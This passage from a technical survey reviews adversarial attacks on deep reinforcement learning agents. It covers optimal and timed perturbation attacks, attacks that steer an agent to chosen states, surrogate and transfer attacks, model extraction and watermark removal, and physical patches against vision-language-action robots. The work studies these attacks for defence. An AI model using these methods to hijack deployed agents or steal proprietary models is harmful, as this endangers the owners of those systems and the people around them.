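The W equation has the same form as the equation for an optimal policy, except that it takes a minimum over false observations rather than a maximum over actions. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst attack on a fixed policy is the optimal policy of a second, ordinary MDP in which the attacker is the agent. The state in this MDP is the true state of the game, the action is the false observation the attacker shows, and the reward is the negative of the victim's reward. The victim's policy never changes, so to the attacker it is part of the environment, like the physics of the ball.

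A finite problem therefore always has a most damaging attack, and the attacker never needs to choose at random. The attacker also doesn't need to know the rules of the game, because any algorithm that can learn to play Pong by trial and error can, in principle, learn to make a Pong agent lose.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), largely the same group, demonstrated this without a neural network in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They computed an exact policy for an agent that crosses a grid to a target while avoiding traps, then let an attacker misreport the agent's position by one cell. Without the attacker, the agent reached the target every time, but the optimal attacker repeatedly made it walk into a trap. The agent's table of actions had no errors, but the agent was vulnerable because it relied on the reported position.

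### How much return can an attacker take?

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper also gives an upper limit on the loss. It depends on how far a false observation can move the agent's action probabilities, measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If an attack moves 0.01 of the probability from "up" to "down" and leaves the rest alone, the distance is 0.01. Let δ be the largest distance that the attacker can cause in any state, and Rmax the largest reward in absolute size. The paper states that

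lost return ≤ 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] Rmax δ

The constant is slightly too small. In adapting a theorem from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the proof appears to drop a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from its first term. With the factor restored, the "1" in the brackets becomes 1/(1 − γ) and the whole expression simplifies to

lost return ≤ 2 Rmax δ / (1 − γ)²

We can also derive the corrected limit directly. At each step, the attacker can move at most δ of the probability from better actions to worse ones. All returns lie between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and +Rmax/(1 − γ), so taking a worse action can lower the return by at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ). The discounted number of steps in an endless episode is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying these three quantities gives the limit, 2δRmax/(1 − γ)².

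A counterexample shows that the constant in the printed formula is too small. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, but an attacker can make it slip with probability 0.01 per step, and it earns −1 at every step from the slip onward. With γ = 0.5, the agent's expected discounted return is 2 without the attack and about 1.921 with it, a loss of 0.079. The printed formula limits the loss to 0.06, while the corrected one limits it to 0.08.

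At γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the correction hardly matters, since the two constants are 19,802 and 20,000. Returns can only lie between −100 and +100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The formula reaches 200 once an attack can change the action probabilities by 1%, so it gives no useful bound for larger changes. In the corridor, where flipping the action at the fork gives δ = 1, its bound is 20,000, although the true loss can't exceed 1. The same problem arises for any DQN agent unless no attack can change any of its actions, because δ jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an attack can change even one.

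Better mathematics would not tighten this limit much. In the slipping example with γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of a slip, the agent's value falls from 100 to about −0.5, a loss of 100.5 against a limit of 200. With a 0.01% chance, the loss is 1.98 and the limit is 2. The formula is therefore almost exact when slips are rare and a wrong action is as harmful in every state as it is on the bridge. It is loose for Pong or the corridor because it does not account for which states allow the agent to recover from a wrong action. A useful guarantee for a particular agent has to include some of that information.

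### Choosing when to attack

Huang and colleagues tested attacks on Atari agents that perturbed every frame and computed each perturbation independently. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, called this the uniform attack. It wastes effort on frames where the agent's action doesn't matter, and it gives a defender more chances to notice. Ideally, an attacker would perturb only the best subset of frames, but an episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible subsets.

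Lin and colleagues used a shortcut. Their strategically timed attack measures how much the agent cares about its next action, as the gap between its highest and lowest action probabilities:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" describes an attack timed by c(s), the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions in state s. For DQN, these probabilities come from a softmax over the Q-values, as in Huang and colleagues' work. The attacker perturbs the frame only when c(s) reaches a threshold, so that the agent takes its least preferred action. In one Pong episode, the agent had almost no preference at step 25, when the ball was far from its paddle, and a perturbation there did not affect the score. At step 84 it strongly preferred to move up, but the attack made it move down and it missed the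 ball.

They tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games, changing no pixel by more than 0.007. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them. That is still a much larger share than the one step in 20 that suffices in the corridor. An Atari episode has many decisive moments, and an agent's preference for one action over others is only a rough guide to them. For example, an agent trained to output action probabilities may strongly favour one action even in a state where every action is equally good.

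Kos and Song used a different signal, the critic's estimate of the current state's value. They attacked an A3C agent in Pong only when this estimate exceeded 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to winning a point. With ε = 0.001, this took about 120 perturbations per episode and was very effective. Perturbing every tenth frame took about 125 per episode and did much less damage. The number of perturbations was almost the same, so the difference came from the timing.

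They also computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between, which worked as well as computing one for every frame. This reduces the attacker's computation by about 90%, but the agent still receives an altered image at every step.

Value and the preference gap can peak at different moments. In the corridor, the value of the agent's position rises steadily as it nears the exit and peaks at the last step, well after the fork. A value threshold low enough to include the fork at step 12 would make the attacker perturb all nine steps from there to the end. The preference gap would select only the fork, if the agent was indifferent everywhere else. Kos and Song's signal works in Pong because good positions and decisive moments often coincide there.

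### Choosing where the agent ends up

An attacker may want something more specific than a low score. Lin and colleagues' "enchanting" attack tries to bring the agent to a chosen state within a set number of steps. The attacker first trains a model that predicts future video frames from the current frames and a sequence of actions. The attack then repeats four stages:

1. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcomes look most like the target, and samples again from sequences similar to those. After several rounds, the best sequence becomes the plan.
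2. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the plan's first action.
3. The agent acts, and the game moves on.
4. The attacker makes a new plan from the resulting state, in case the agent did not do as intended.

For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. Difficulty predicting the game, rather than difficulty controlling the agent, therefore limited the attack.

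The test was fairly lenient in two respects. Lin and colleagues generated the targets by taking random actions from the agent's current position, so every target was reachable but not necessarily harmful. They also counted an attack as successful if the final image was close enough to the target image. Much of an Atari screen is background, so two images can be close even when the objects that matter are in different places.

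Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, gave the attacker a reward function instead of a target state. They placed a second network in front of a trained DQN agent to read each input and add a small perturbation to it. They then trained the two networks as one DQN on the attacker's reward, adjusting only the second network's weights. The attacker needs the agent's gradients during this training, but afterwards can produce each perturbation with a single pass through the second network.

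Tretschk and colleagues attacked eight Pong agents with perturbations they describe as "quasi-perceptible", so a person might have noticed them. The attacker received a reward of 1 whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line, and the attack made the agents pursue that goal. Hitting that line requires returning the ball, which the agents had already learned to do. The result therefore shows that an attacker can redirect an agent's skill, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker can make an agent do something it learned to avoid. In their motivating example, a delivery vehicle brings its cargo to the attacker's address, which would also mostly reuse existing skills.

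### Learning the strongest attack

Zhang and colleagues put the idea of a learning attacker into practice in 2021. Their attacker is a neural network that takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the permitted size. They trained it using PPO, with the negative of the victim's reward as its own. Training requires running the victim many times but doesn't require its gradients. The attacker's reward has no penalty for perturbing, so it attacks at every step.

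They tested it on PPO agents that control four simulated robots. These agents observe between 11 and 111 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than images. For each robot, they trained 21 agents and reported results for the one with median robustness. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

| Robot | Limit ε on each reading | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action | Lowest estimated value | Learned attack |
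|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The columns differ in how far ahead the attacker looks. The "largest change of action" attack pushes each action as far as it can from the intended one and ignores the consequences. The "lowest estimated value" attack first learns to estimate the victim's expected return after each action, as if the victim will behave normally from the next step on. It then steers the victim towards the action with the lowest estimate. Only the learned attacker takes its own later interference into account when planning, as the equation for W requires.

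For Ant and HalfCheetah, this planning made the attack much more damaging. The older attacks made the robots stop, which left them with a small positive return. The learned attack made them run in the wrong direction, which made their return negative. For Walker2d, the difference between 1,336 and 1,086 is smaller than the variation between episodes, so the learned attack's advantage is less certain. The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks when describing this attacker because a neural network trained by trial and error only approximates the best attack, so the true worst-case returns could be even lower.

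This method is much harder with images because the attacker's action is a complete false observation. For an Atari agent, that means choosing 28,224 numbers at every step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that most of this choice is irrelevant, because a false image affects the game only through the action probabilities it produces, and an Atari agent has at most 18 actions.

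PA-AD, the attack by Sun and colleagues, splits the work between two parts. A learning agent called the director decides how the victim's action probabilities should shift, for instance away from "up" and towards "down". A separate procedure, the actor (unrelated to the actor in actor-critic methods), uses the victim's gradients to find an image within the perturbation budget that shifts the probabilities as far as possible in that direction. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the most damaging policies the attacker can force on the victim lies at the outer edge of the set of such policies, so the director only has to find the right direction.

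The director also learns to plan ahead. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a short-sighted attacker that only stops the victim from taking its best action at each step. The strongest attacker may cause the victim a smaller loss now to lead it towards a trap. The researchers report that PA-AD outperformed earlier attacks across various Atari games and simulated robots, in many cases with very small attack budgets.

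The optimality proof for PA-AD applies to the attack that training aims for, but does not guarantee that training finds it. The director may learn a poor strategy, and the actor's gradient search may miss the most effective image. PA-AD also requires the victim's parameters. The learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues does not, but it has to run the victim throughout its training episodes, which is easy with a copy in a simulator and much harder with somebody else's robot.

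## Attacking or copying a network the attacker cannot read

Most of the attacks described so far need either the victim's gradients or a copy of the victim to practise on, and a company that deploys an agent may provide neither. The attacker can instead train a second network, called a surrogate, use it to compute a perturbation, and apply that perturbation to the real agent's input. This relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others trained for the same task. Szegedy and colleagues first observed it in image classifiers.

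### Why separately trained networks share weak directions

The weighted sum shows how little two networks need to have in common. Suppose the target's score is w·x, but the attacker has only a surrogate with weights v and therefore adds ε·sign(v) to the image. If the target's weights all have size m, and the signs of w and v agree on a share p of the n inputs, the target's score shifts by

εnm(2p − 1)

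because each agreement adds εm and each disagreement subtracts it. When p = 1, this is the full white-box shift. When p = 0.55, only slightly better than tossing a coin, it is a tenth of that. For the Pong agent's 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, a tenth is still 2.8 average weights, about 17 times the typical shift from random signs. An attacker with a poor surrogate can also make up for it with a larger ε, although the change becomes easier to see.

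The fragile-feature account of adversarial examples may explain why the signs agree. If the fragile patterns are in the data, two networks trained on similar data will probably both use them. This is less certain for agents, since each one gathers its own data. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2020), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a looser condition. They argue that the surrogate can do a different job from the target, and even have a different kind of output, as long as its gradients with respect to the image have a similar shape.

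### Training a surrogate in the same environment

Huang and colleagues tested transfer between their Atari agents in both of their black-box settings. The surrogate was another agent trained with the same algorithm if the attacker knew the target's algorithm, and an agent trained with a different algorithm otherwise. They tried every pairing of their best agents.

Attacks with full access to the target did the most damage, followed by transfer between agents trained with the same algorithm, then transfer between algorithms. Transfer between algorithms still lowered scores significantly in most games, especially at larger ε. But the ℓ1 attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, worked nearly as well across algorithms as with full access for most combinations of game and algorithm. This attack may depend so little on the particular network because a fake ball would probably mislead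 any agent that has learned to follow the ball.

All of these agents used the same network design, so even the attacker who did not know the algorithm had the right design.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, used transfer against a DQN agent that was still learning. Their attacker sees the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and can alter each frame before the agent receives it, but cannot change the score or read the network. The attack on a Pong agent works as follows:

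1. Before the agent starts training, the attacker trains a separate DQN to lose, using the negative of the game score as its reward.
2. The attacker creates a replica of the agent's network with random weights.
3. At each step, the attacker looks up what the losing policy would do in the next frame. The attacker then uses the replica to find a small change to that frame that makes the losing action look best.
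4. The agent receives the altered frame and learns from it, while the replica trains on the same experience.

The attacked agent soon fell behind an unattacked one and kept losing. In a separate test, more than 70% of the perturbations computed on one Q-network also affected a second. That test favoured the attacker, because the two networks had similar designs and trained on the same replay memory. The main experiment compared rewards during the attack, so it doesn't show how badly the agent would play afterwards.

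### Eavesdropping without access to the environment

Huang and colleagues' attacker could train surrogates in the game itself. Inkawhich and colleagues studied an attacker who has no access to the environment but can alter the frames and eavesdrop on some of the signals between agent and environment. They give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server that runs the agent. The server returns the actions on another channel, which may be encrypted.

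They trained a different stand-in for each set of signals and tested the attacks on DQN and PPO agents in four Atari games. The last column shows the comparison with a surrogate agent trained in the game itself.

| What the attacker sees | What the stand-in learns to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | The next frame | Generally weaker, but roughly equal in Breakout |
| Frames and rewards | The discounted sum of future rewards | Generally needed a larger ε to match |
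| Frames and actions | The agent's action | Comparable in all four games |
| Frames, actions and rewards | Any of the above, plus the next frame after each possible action | Could also time its attacks, better than at random but worse than with a surrogate |

An attacker who sees only frames can learn something about the policy, because the paddle's movement from one frame to the next reveals the action. In Breakout, the agent's paddle is the only thing the previous frame doesn't determine, so predicting the next frame amounts to predicting the action. In Pong, the stand-in must also predict the opponent's movement.

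Small random noise alone badly hurt the ordinary agents in these experiments, but noise up to 0.02 hardly changed the play of Kos and Song's Pong agent. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore attacked agents trained to tolerate noise, which makes it more likely that the damage came from transfer. They also found that an attack with many small steps did poorly compared with a single-step attack. A multi-step attack follows the stand-in's gradients more closely, so it may exploit details that the target doesn't share.

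The attacker needs to watch the agent for a long time. Each stand-in network trained for 30 passes over a buffer of 100,000 observed steps, in batches of 64, then repeated this with fresh buffers for up to 2.5 million training iterations. If an iteration is one batch, that comes to about 53 buffers, or 5.3 million steps. At 15 decisions a second, a common rate for Atari agents, this is about four days of continuous play. The experiments did not establish how much less observation would be enough.

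### One perturbation for every frame

FGSM computes a new perturbation for each frame, but a single perturbation can work on many frames. Suppose a policy scores each action a as wₐ·s, where s is the observation, and takes the action with the highest score. Adding c·w_b to the observation, for some small positive number c, raises action b's score by c|w_b|² whatever the observation was. If the other actions' weights point in sufficiently different directions, their scores rise less, so the same perturbation pushes the agent towards b in every state.

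Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed such patterns for DQN, PPO and A2C agents (A2C is another actor-critic method) in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The attacker records one episode and keeps the frames in which the agent's action seems to matter. The algorithm goes through these frames, and whenever the current pattern fails to change the agent's action, it adjusts the pattern just enough to succeed, while keeping the change to each pixel within ε. It stops once the pattern changes the action in 95% of the frames.

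At ε = 0.01, the reusable patterns reduced the agents' performance to the minimum in every case except the PPO agent in Freeway. A Pong DQN agent that had won every game 21–0 lost every game 0–21. Computing that agent's pattern beforehand took about 36 seconds, but adding it to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds. FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds per input, which is also well within the 17 milliseconds between frames. The bigger problem for FGSM is that the agent's input includes earlier frames already in its memory. An attacker who computes a perturbation for the whole stack would have to change those earlier frames, whereas one who already has the pattern can alter each frame as it arrives.

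The attacker in this work copies the target's weights to compute the pattern, so this is a white-box attack. An attacker who reuses a perturbation computes nothing during play but still needs the network, or a good surrogate, beforehand. *CopyCAT*, a related method, prepares one pattern for each action, so the attacker can choose what the agent does. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), reusable patterns are less effective than perturbations made for each observation.

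A perturbation computed in one game may even work in a different one. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a perturbation from one frame of one Atari game and added it to every frame of another. The perturbation was small enough that random noise of the same size had little effect. Korkmaz measured the impact on a scale where 0 is the agent's normal score and 1 is the score from taking the worst action in every state. Korkmaz used two attack methods that both look for the smallest change that alters the agent's action, but the elastic-net method favours changes to fewer pixels.

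| Game under attack | Random noise | Elastic-net, from another game | Carlini–Wagner, from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Road Runner | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| James Bond | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Time Pilot | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Korkmaz concludes that agents in different games learn the same fragile features. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes this as evidence that the policies have an approximately linear structure, as in the example with wₐ. The elastic-net results support some kind of sharing, but the Carlini–Wagner method had no more effect than noise in three of the six games. Part of the damage may also come from repeating one action. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the changed actions became the same action, which left the player stuck in a position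 that almost any other action would have escaped.

If the finding holds more widely, an attacker could prepare a perturbation on a public game without seeing the target's environment. The attacker would still need a way to alter the target's input, and the table suggests that success would be hard to predict without a trial.

### Copying the agent

Model extraction aims to produce a working copy of the network, which an attacker might want to sell or use as well as attack, whereas the stand-ins in the snooping attacks only have to produce useful gradients. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) presented what they describe as the first model extraction attack on deep reinforcement learning in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*. Their attacker can run the agent in its normal environment and record the states and actions, but does not see the action probabilities or know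 the training algorithm or the network's design.

The attack starts by identifying the algorithm used to train the agent. Chen and colleagues trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms (DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR), recorded 50 action sequences from each agent and trained a classifier to name the algorithm from a sequence. The classifier is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. On Cart-Pole, a simple task in which an agent moves a cart left or right to balance a pole, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised 99% of PPO sequences but only 54% of ACER ones.

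The random split could put sequences from the same agent in both the training and test sets, which would make the task easier. Accuracy was 72% to 80% in a fairer test, which used agents whose learning rates, training lengths or network designs differed from those in the classifier's training data. An attacker can also record several runs and take the classifier's most common answer.

The attacker then trains the copy using generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). One network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the target's sequences of states and actions from the copy's. The copy, trained with the algorithm that the classifier predicted, learns to produce sequences that the discriminator misclassifies as the target's. If the copy earns less reward than the target, the attacker starts another round. Identifying the algorithm matters, because when Chen and colleagues used PPO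 to imitate an ACER agent, the copy never reached the target's reward.

GAIL has to run the copy in the environment, unlike the snooping attacks, which train their stand-ins on recordings alone. Chen and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as training a new agent from scratch, so the attacker saves little. The main gain is that the attacker gets a copy that behaves like this particular target without having to know the reward its owner designed.

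### How close the copy is

Chen and colleagues measure the copy's accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how close the copy's total reward comes to the target's. Fidelity is how closely its action probabilities match the target's in the same states, including states where the target acts badly. A copy could have high accuracy and low fidelity if it balanced the pole in a different way.

They report 100% accuracy, which means that the successful copies earned the same reward as the target. Not every attempt succeeded, which is why the attack allows for repeated rounds. The fidelity figure of 97% is the share of states in which the difference between a PPO target and its copy, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, was below 0.05. For two sets of action probabilities p and q with average m, they define it as

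d(p, q) = KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p(a) log( p(a)/m(a) )

It is zero when p and q are identical. The threshold of 0.05 is fairly generous, because a target that goes left 50% of the time and a copy that goes left 70% of the time differ by only 0.042 (using natural logarithms) and would count as a match. The comparison with a new agent is more informative. An agent trained from scratch with the same algorithm differed from the target much more than the copy did, so the copy had learned habits of the target that the task and algorithm alone do not produce.

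Both figures come from Cart-Pole, where the agent has only two actions and observes four numbers. Chen and colleagues expect the method to work on harder tasks, but the imitation experiments don't test this.

Copying behaviour is also different from recovering parameters, which Chen and colleagues did not attempt. Many sets of weights produce the same outputs. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes stealing a model's function from stealing its architecture, such as its layer structure.

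An attacker does not need the target network's weights to get its gradients, since any network with identical outputs for every input near a frame also has identical gradients there. But a copy that matches the target's actions on ordinary frames may still respond differently to small changes in those frames, so attacks designed on the copy may fail against the target.

Chen and colleagues tested transfer in Pong by computing 1,000 FGSM examples on each surrogate. The attacks succeeded more often from an extracted copy in the target's algorithm family than from an agent trained with a different algorithm. This doesn't show that copying helped, because Huang and colleagues had already found that attacks transfer better between uncopied agents that share an algorithm. Separating the two effects would require comparing the copy with an uncopied agent trained with the target's algorithm. The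 perturbations were also large, at ε = 0.15.

### Few observations and rare states

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) measured how the number of observations affects an attack. They recorded 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 steps from Cart-Pole agents and trained a copy on each recording. The copies could also practise in the environment and see its rewards. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 500 in an episode, at which a perturbation computed on the copy changed the original agent's action.

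| Target | 5,000 steps observed | 2,500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO | 174 | 113 | 75 |

Transfer falls for all three targets, but at very different rates. A rough copy is more useful for deciding when to attack. In a separate experiment, Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every perturbation would succeed and used the copy only to choose when to attack. After observing 1,000 steps, the attacker needed about 11 perturbations per episode to remove nearly all of the DQN agent's return, compared with 7 after observing 5,000 steps.

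More observations of normal play would still leave gaps, because the recording contains only the states that the agent visits. In other states, the copy's behaviour depends on how its network happens to generalise. An owner can watermark an agent by training it to take a fixed sequence of actions in a few artificial states that never occur in normal use, so recordings of normal play miss them. If a suspected copy takes the same actions in those states, the owner has evidence of theft.

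Chen and colleagues copied watermarked DQN, PPO and A2C agents on Cart-Pole. The copies earned the same reward as the originals in normal play but did not reproduce the watermark. Copying an agent therefore removes this kind of watermark even if the thief doesn't know it exists. The result is also direct evidence that the copy matches the original only in situations where the attacker has observed it. This would matter to an attacker studying how a driving agent handles a rare emergency, since the recordings of the agent might contain none.

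Research on other kinds of model suggests that the choice of queries matters as much as their number. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reports that extraction achieves high fidelity when the attacker's data resembles the target's training data. Chen and colleagues' attacker had this advantage because the target was running in its normal environment. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes attackers who have no such data and generate their own queries, using the target's answers to improve them. That approach is harder to use on an agent if the attacker can't choose what the agent observes. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research on the security of reinforcement learning remained comparatively limited. Results on Cart-Pole are a weak basis for judging how easily someone could copy a modern robot's policy.

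Common defences for classifiers hide or blur the confidence scores, which does not help when the attacker uses only the actions. Looking for unusual queries does not help much either, because the attacker's queries are ordinary states. Behzadan and Hsu suggest making the agent choose at random among actions whose Q-values are within a limit Ω of the best, so that its behaviour is harder to imitate. The comparison in their printed algorithm is reversed and would admit the actions that lose at least Ω. They did not test the idea, and it could greatly reduce the agent's return, because a loss of Ω at every step can add up to Ω/(1 − γ) over an episode, or 100Ω when γ = 0.99.

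## Perception in robots, vehicles and screen-reading agents

The attacks on Atari agents altered pixel values already inside a computer. A robot gets its images from a camera, and a stranger who walks up to it cannot edit those values directly. How much an attacker can change, and how precisely, depends on where they interfere with the image between the scene and the policy.

### From the scene to the policy

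| Stage | What happens | What an attacker could change | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Objects reflect light | Objects, surfaces and lighting | The place where the robot works |
| Sensor | A lens focuses the light and a chip measures its brightness at each pixel | The incoming light, with a lamp aimed at the lens or a sticker on it | A clear line to the camera, or a hand on it |
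| Digitisation | The camera rounds each measurement to one of 256 levels | The stored image, in whole levels | The camera's software, or the link that carries the video |
| Preprocessing | A program crops and shrinks the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 | The rescaled numbers, by any amount | The robot's computer |
| Encoder | The first layers of the network turn the numbers into features | The features themselves | The robot's computer, while the network runs |

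On a scale from 0 to 1, one 8-bit level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A pixel at level 100 has a value of 0.3922, and a perturbation of 0.001 raises it to 0.3932, or level 100.255. If a program then stores the image in 8 bits, the pixel returns to level 100. This rounding removes any change smaller than half a level, so an attacker using the Atari perturbations of 0.001 needed access to the image after the last rounding.

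Shrinking the image can make such fine changes possible again. If the program averages each group of four pixels into one without rounding, raising one of the four by a single level raises the average by a quarter of a level, or about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can alter only the full-size 8-bit image can therefore change the shrunken image in steps smaller than one level, as long as nothing rounds the result later.

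A tiny attack from outside the camera can survive the rounding of pixel values. The light that reaches the sensor can have any brightness, so an increase of 0.001 pushes about one pixel in four up to the next level, and the average change is still 0.001. Alignment is a harder problem for the attacker. The gradient attack picks a sign for each pixel, but a pattern on a wall shifts across the pixel grid as soon as the camera moves. Once the signs land on the wrong pixels, the harm can fall towards that of random noise.

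Attackers in the physical world therefore make larger changes to a smaller area. An adversarial patch is a picture, usually printed, that covers a small part of the view and can show anything. In the weighted-sum model, changing a share f of the pixels by an average of c, with the right signs, shifts the score by f·c·n·m, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A patch that covers 5% of a mid-grey image and turns each pixel it covers black or white (c = 0.5) shifts the score by 0.025nm. This is the same shift as changing every pixel by 0.025, which is 25 times the size of the Atari perturbation.

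The patch must also work from different angles, at different distances and in different light. The usual method, expectation over transformation, builds this variation into the optimisation:

p* = the patch p that maximises E[ J(x with T(p) pasted in) ]

J is the attacker's measure of harm, x is a random frame, and T is a random change to the patch, such as a rotation or a shift in brightness. The attacker draws several frames and transformations, averages the gradients and adjusts the patch's colours, and repeats this thousands of times. A detail that does harm from only one angle adds little to the average, so a patch that works in every view is weaker in any one view than a patch made for that view alone.

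### What the attacker must know

In a policy trained end to end, such as the DQN agent, every layer between the pixels and the action learns from reward, so no separate part of the network has a public counterpart. An attacker needs the policy's weights, or a surrogate trained in the same environment or on recordings of the agent. All of these are hard to get for a company's private robot.

Other systems separate perception from control. A car might use a network trained on labelled road images to estimate its distance from the middle of its lane, and a simple formula to steer that distance to zero. The attacker then needs only the perception network, or one like it, and a rough idea of how the controller reacts. If marks on the road shift the estimate by 30 cm, a controller that works correctly will hold the car 30 cm off centre. The result would be much the same if the controller were a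 policy trained with reinforcement learning. This design lets the defender check the estimates for impossible changes, such as a jump of a metre between two frames, though a slow drift would pass that check.

The third design, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) divides a VLA into a vision encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output for a language model, the language model itself, and an action head. Developers usually take the first three parts from a publicly available model that answers questions about pictures, then train the whole on recorded robot demonstrations. The models in the patch tests below learned mainly by imitating such demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

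The attacker can then work on the public ancestor without using the robot's own model. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, tried this on three VLAs. OpenVLA and UniVLA descend from the public model Prismatic-7B, and π0.5 descends from PaliGemma-3B. One version of the attack scrambles the ancestor's description of the scene. Another suppresses the visual evidence for words in the instruction, such as the name of the object to pick up. Apart from the ancestor, the attacker needs only public images and instructions that resemble the robot's tasks.

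Pang and colleagues report that these patches substantially lowered the robots' success, especially with the correct ancestor model and on tasks that require locating something precisely. The patches had almost no effect on policies whose training had greatly changed the shared features, or on policies whose action head refines its output in many small steps. The robot tests ran in simulation, and the real-world tests used still images.

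OpenVLA completed 69% of its simulated tasks without a patch, 49% with a control patch of random noise and 48% with a plain grey one. Each control patch covered 5% of the image at a random spot. Anything unexpected in view can lower the robot's success rate by about 20 percentage points, so in results of this kind, only the drop beyond that is evidence of an inherited adversarial weakness.

A developer could also train one of these public models further with reinforcement learning. The policy would start with the same encoder. Pang and colleagues did not test this case, but by their account the weakness would persist to the extent that training left the encoder's features unchanged.

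### Where a world model breaks

Dreamer agents, whose policies train on a world model's compressed (latent) states, fall between the designs. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four agents from this family, all trained with reinforcement learning, on 20 simulated tasks: ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and ten balancing and movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The attacker can read the whole network and may change every pixel by up to ε.

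The benchmark compares five goals for the attacker's gradient calculation. The table shows in how many of the 80 agent-task pairings each goal did the most damage. It also gives scores for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents. A score is the average performance over a range of values of ε, and 1 would mean perfect performance at every value.

| What the attack tries to do | Most damaging, out of 80 | R2-Dreamer, arm tasks | R2-Dreamer, balance and movement |
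|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | – | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Push the action probabilities away from normal | 12 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Make the choice of action more random | 28 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Lower the critic's value estimate | 32 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Move the latent state away from normal | 4 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Make the observed state disagree with the predicted one | 4 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

The counts exaggerate the differences between the attacks. On the balance and movement tasks, R2-Dreamer scored nearly the same whether the attack targeted the critic or the action probabilities. All five attacks did far more harm than random noise.

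The critic's place at the top of the list is odd, because a standard Dreamer agent does not use its critic after training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a corrupted value estimate itself destabilises behaviour. A likelier explanation is that the critic and the actor read the same latent state. An image that sharply lowers the critic's value estimate does so by changing that state, and the actor then responds to a situation that does not exist. Every one of these attacks enters through the encoder and does its damage through the actor, so if this explanation is right, the benchmark shows which attack objectives produce harmful images but not which part of the world model failed.

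A world model also has memory, so a false frame may keep misleading the agent after the attack has stopped. Zhang and colleagues tested this on four tasks. When the attack targeted the critic, R2-Dreamer scored 0.44 with every frame altered, 0.68 with only the first half of the episode attacked and 0.74 with only the second half attacked. They attribute the gap between the halves to early errors that persist in memory. Part of the gap may be physical, since a simulated walker that falls early has to get up again whatever it remembers. Altering every second frame also gave 0.68, but altering every fourth frame gave 0.89, so a few clean frames in a row seem to correct most of the error.

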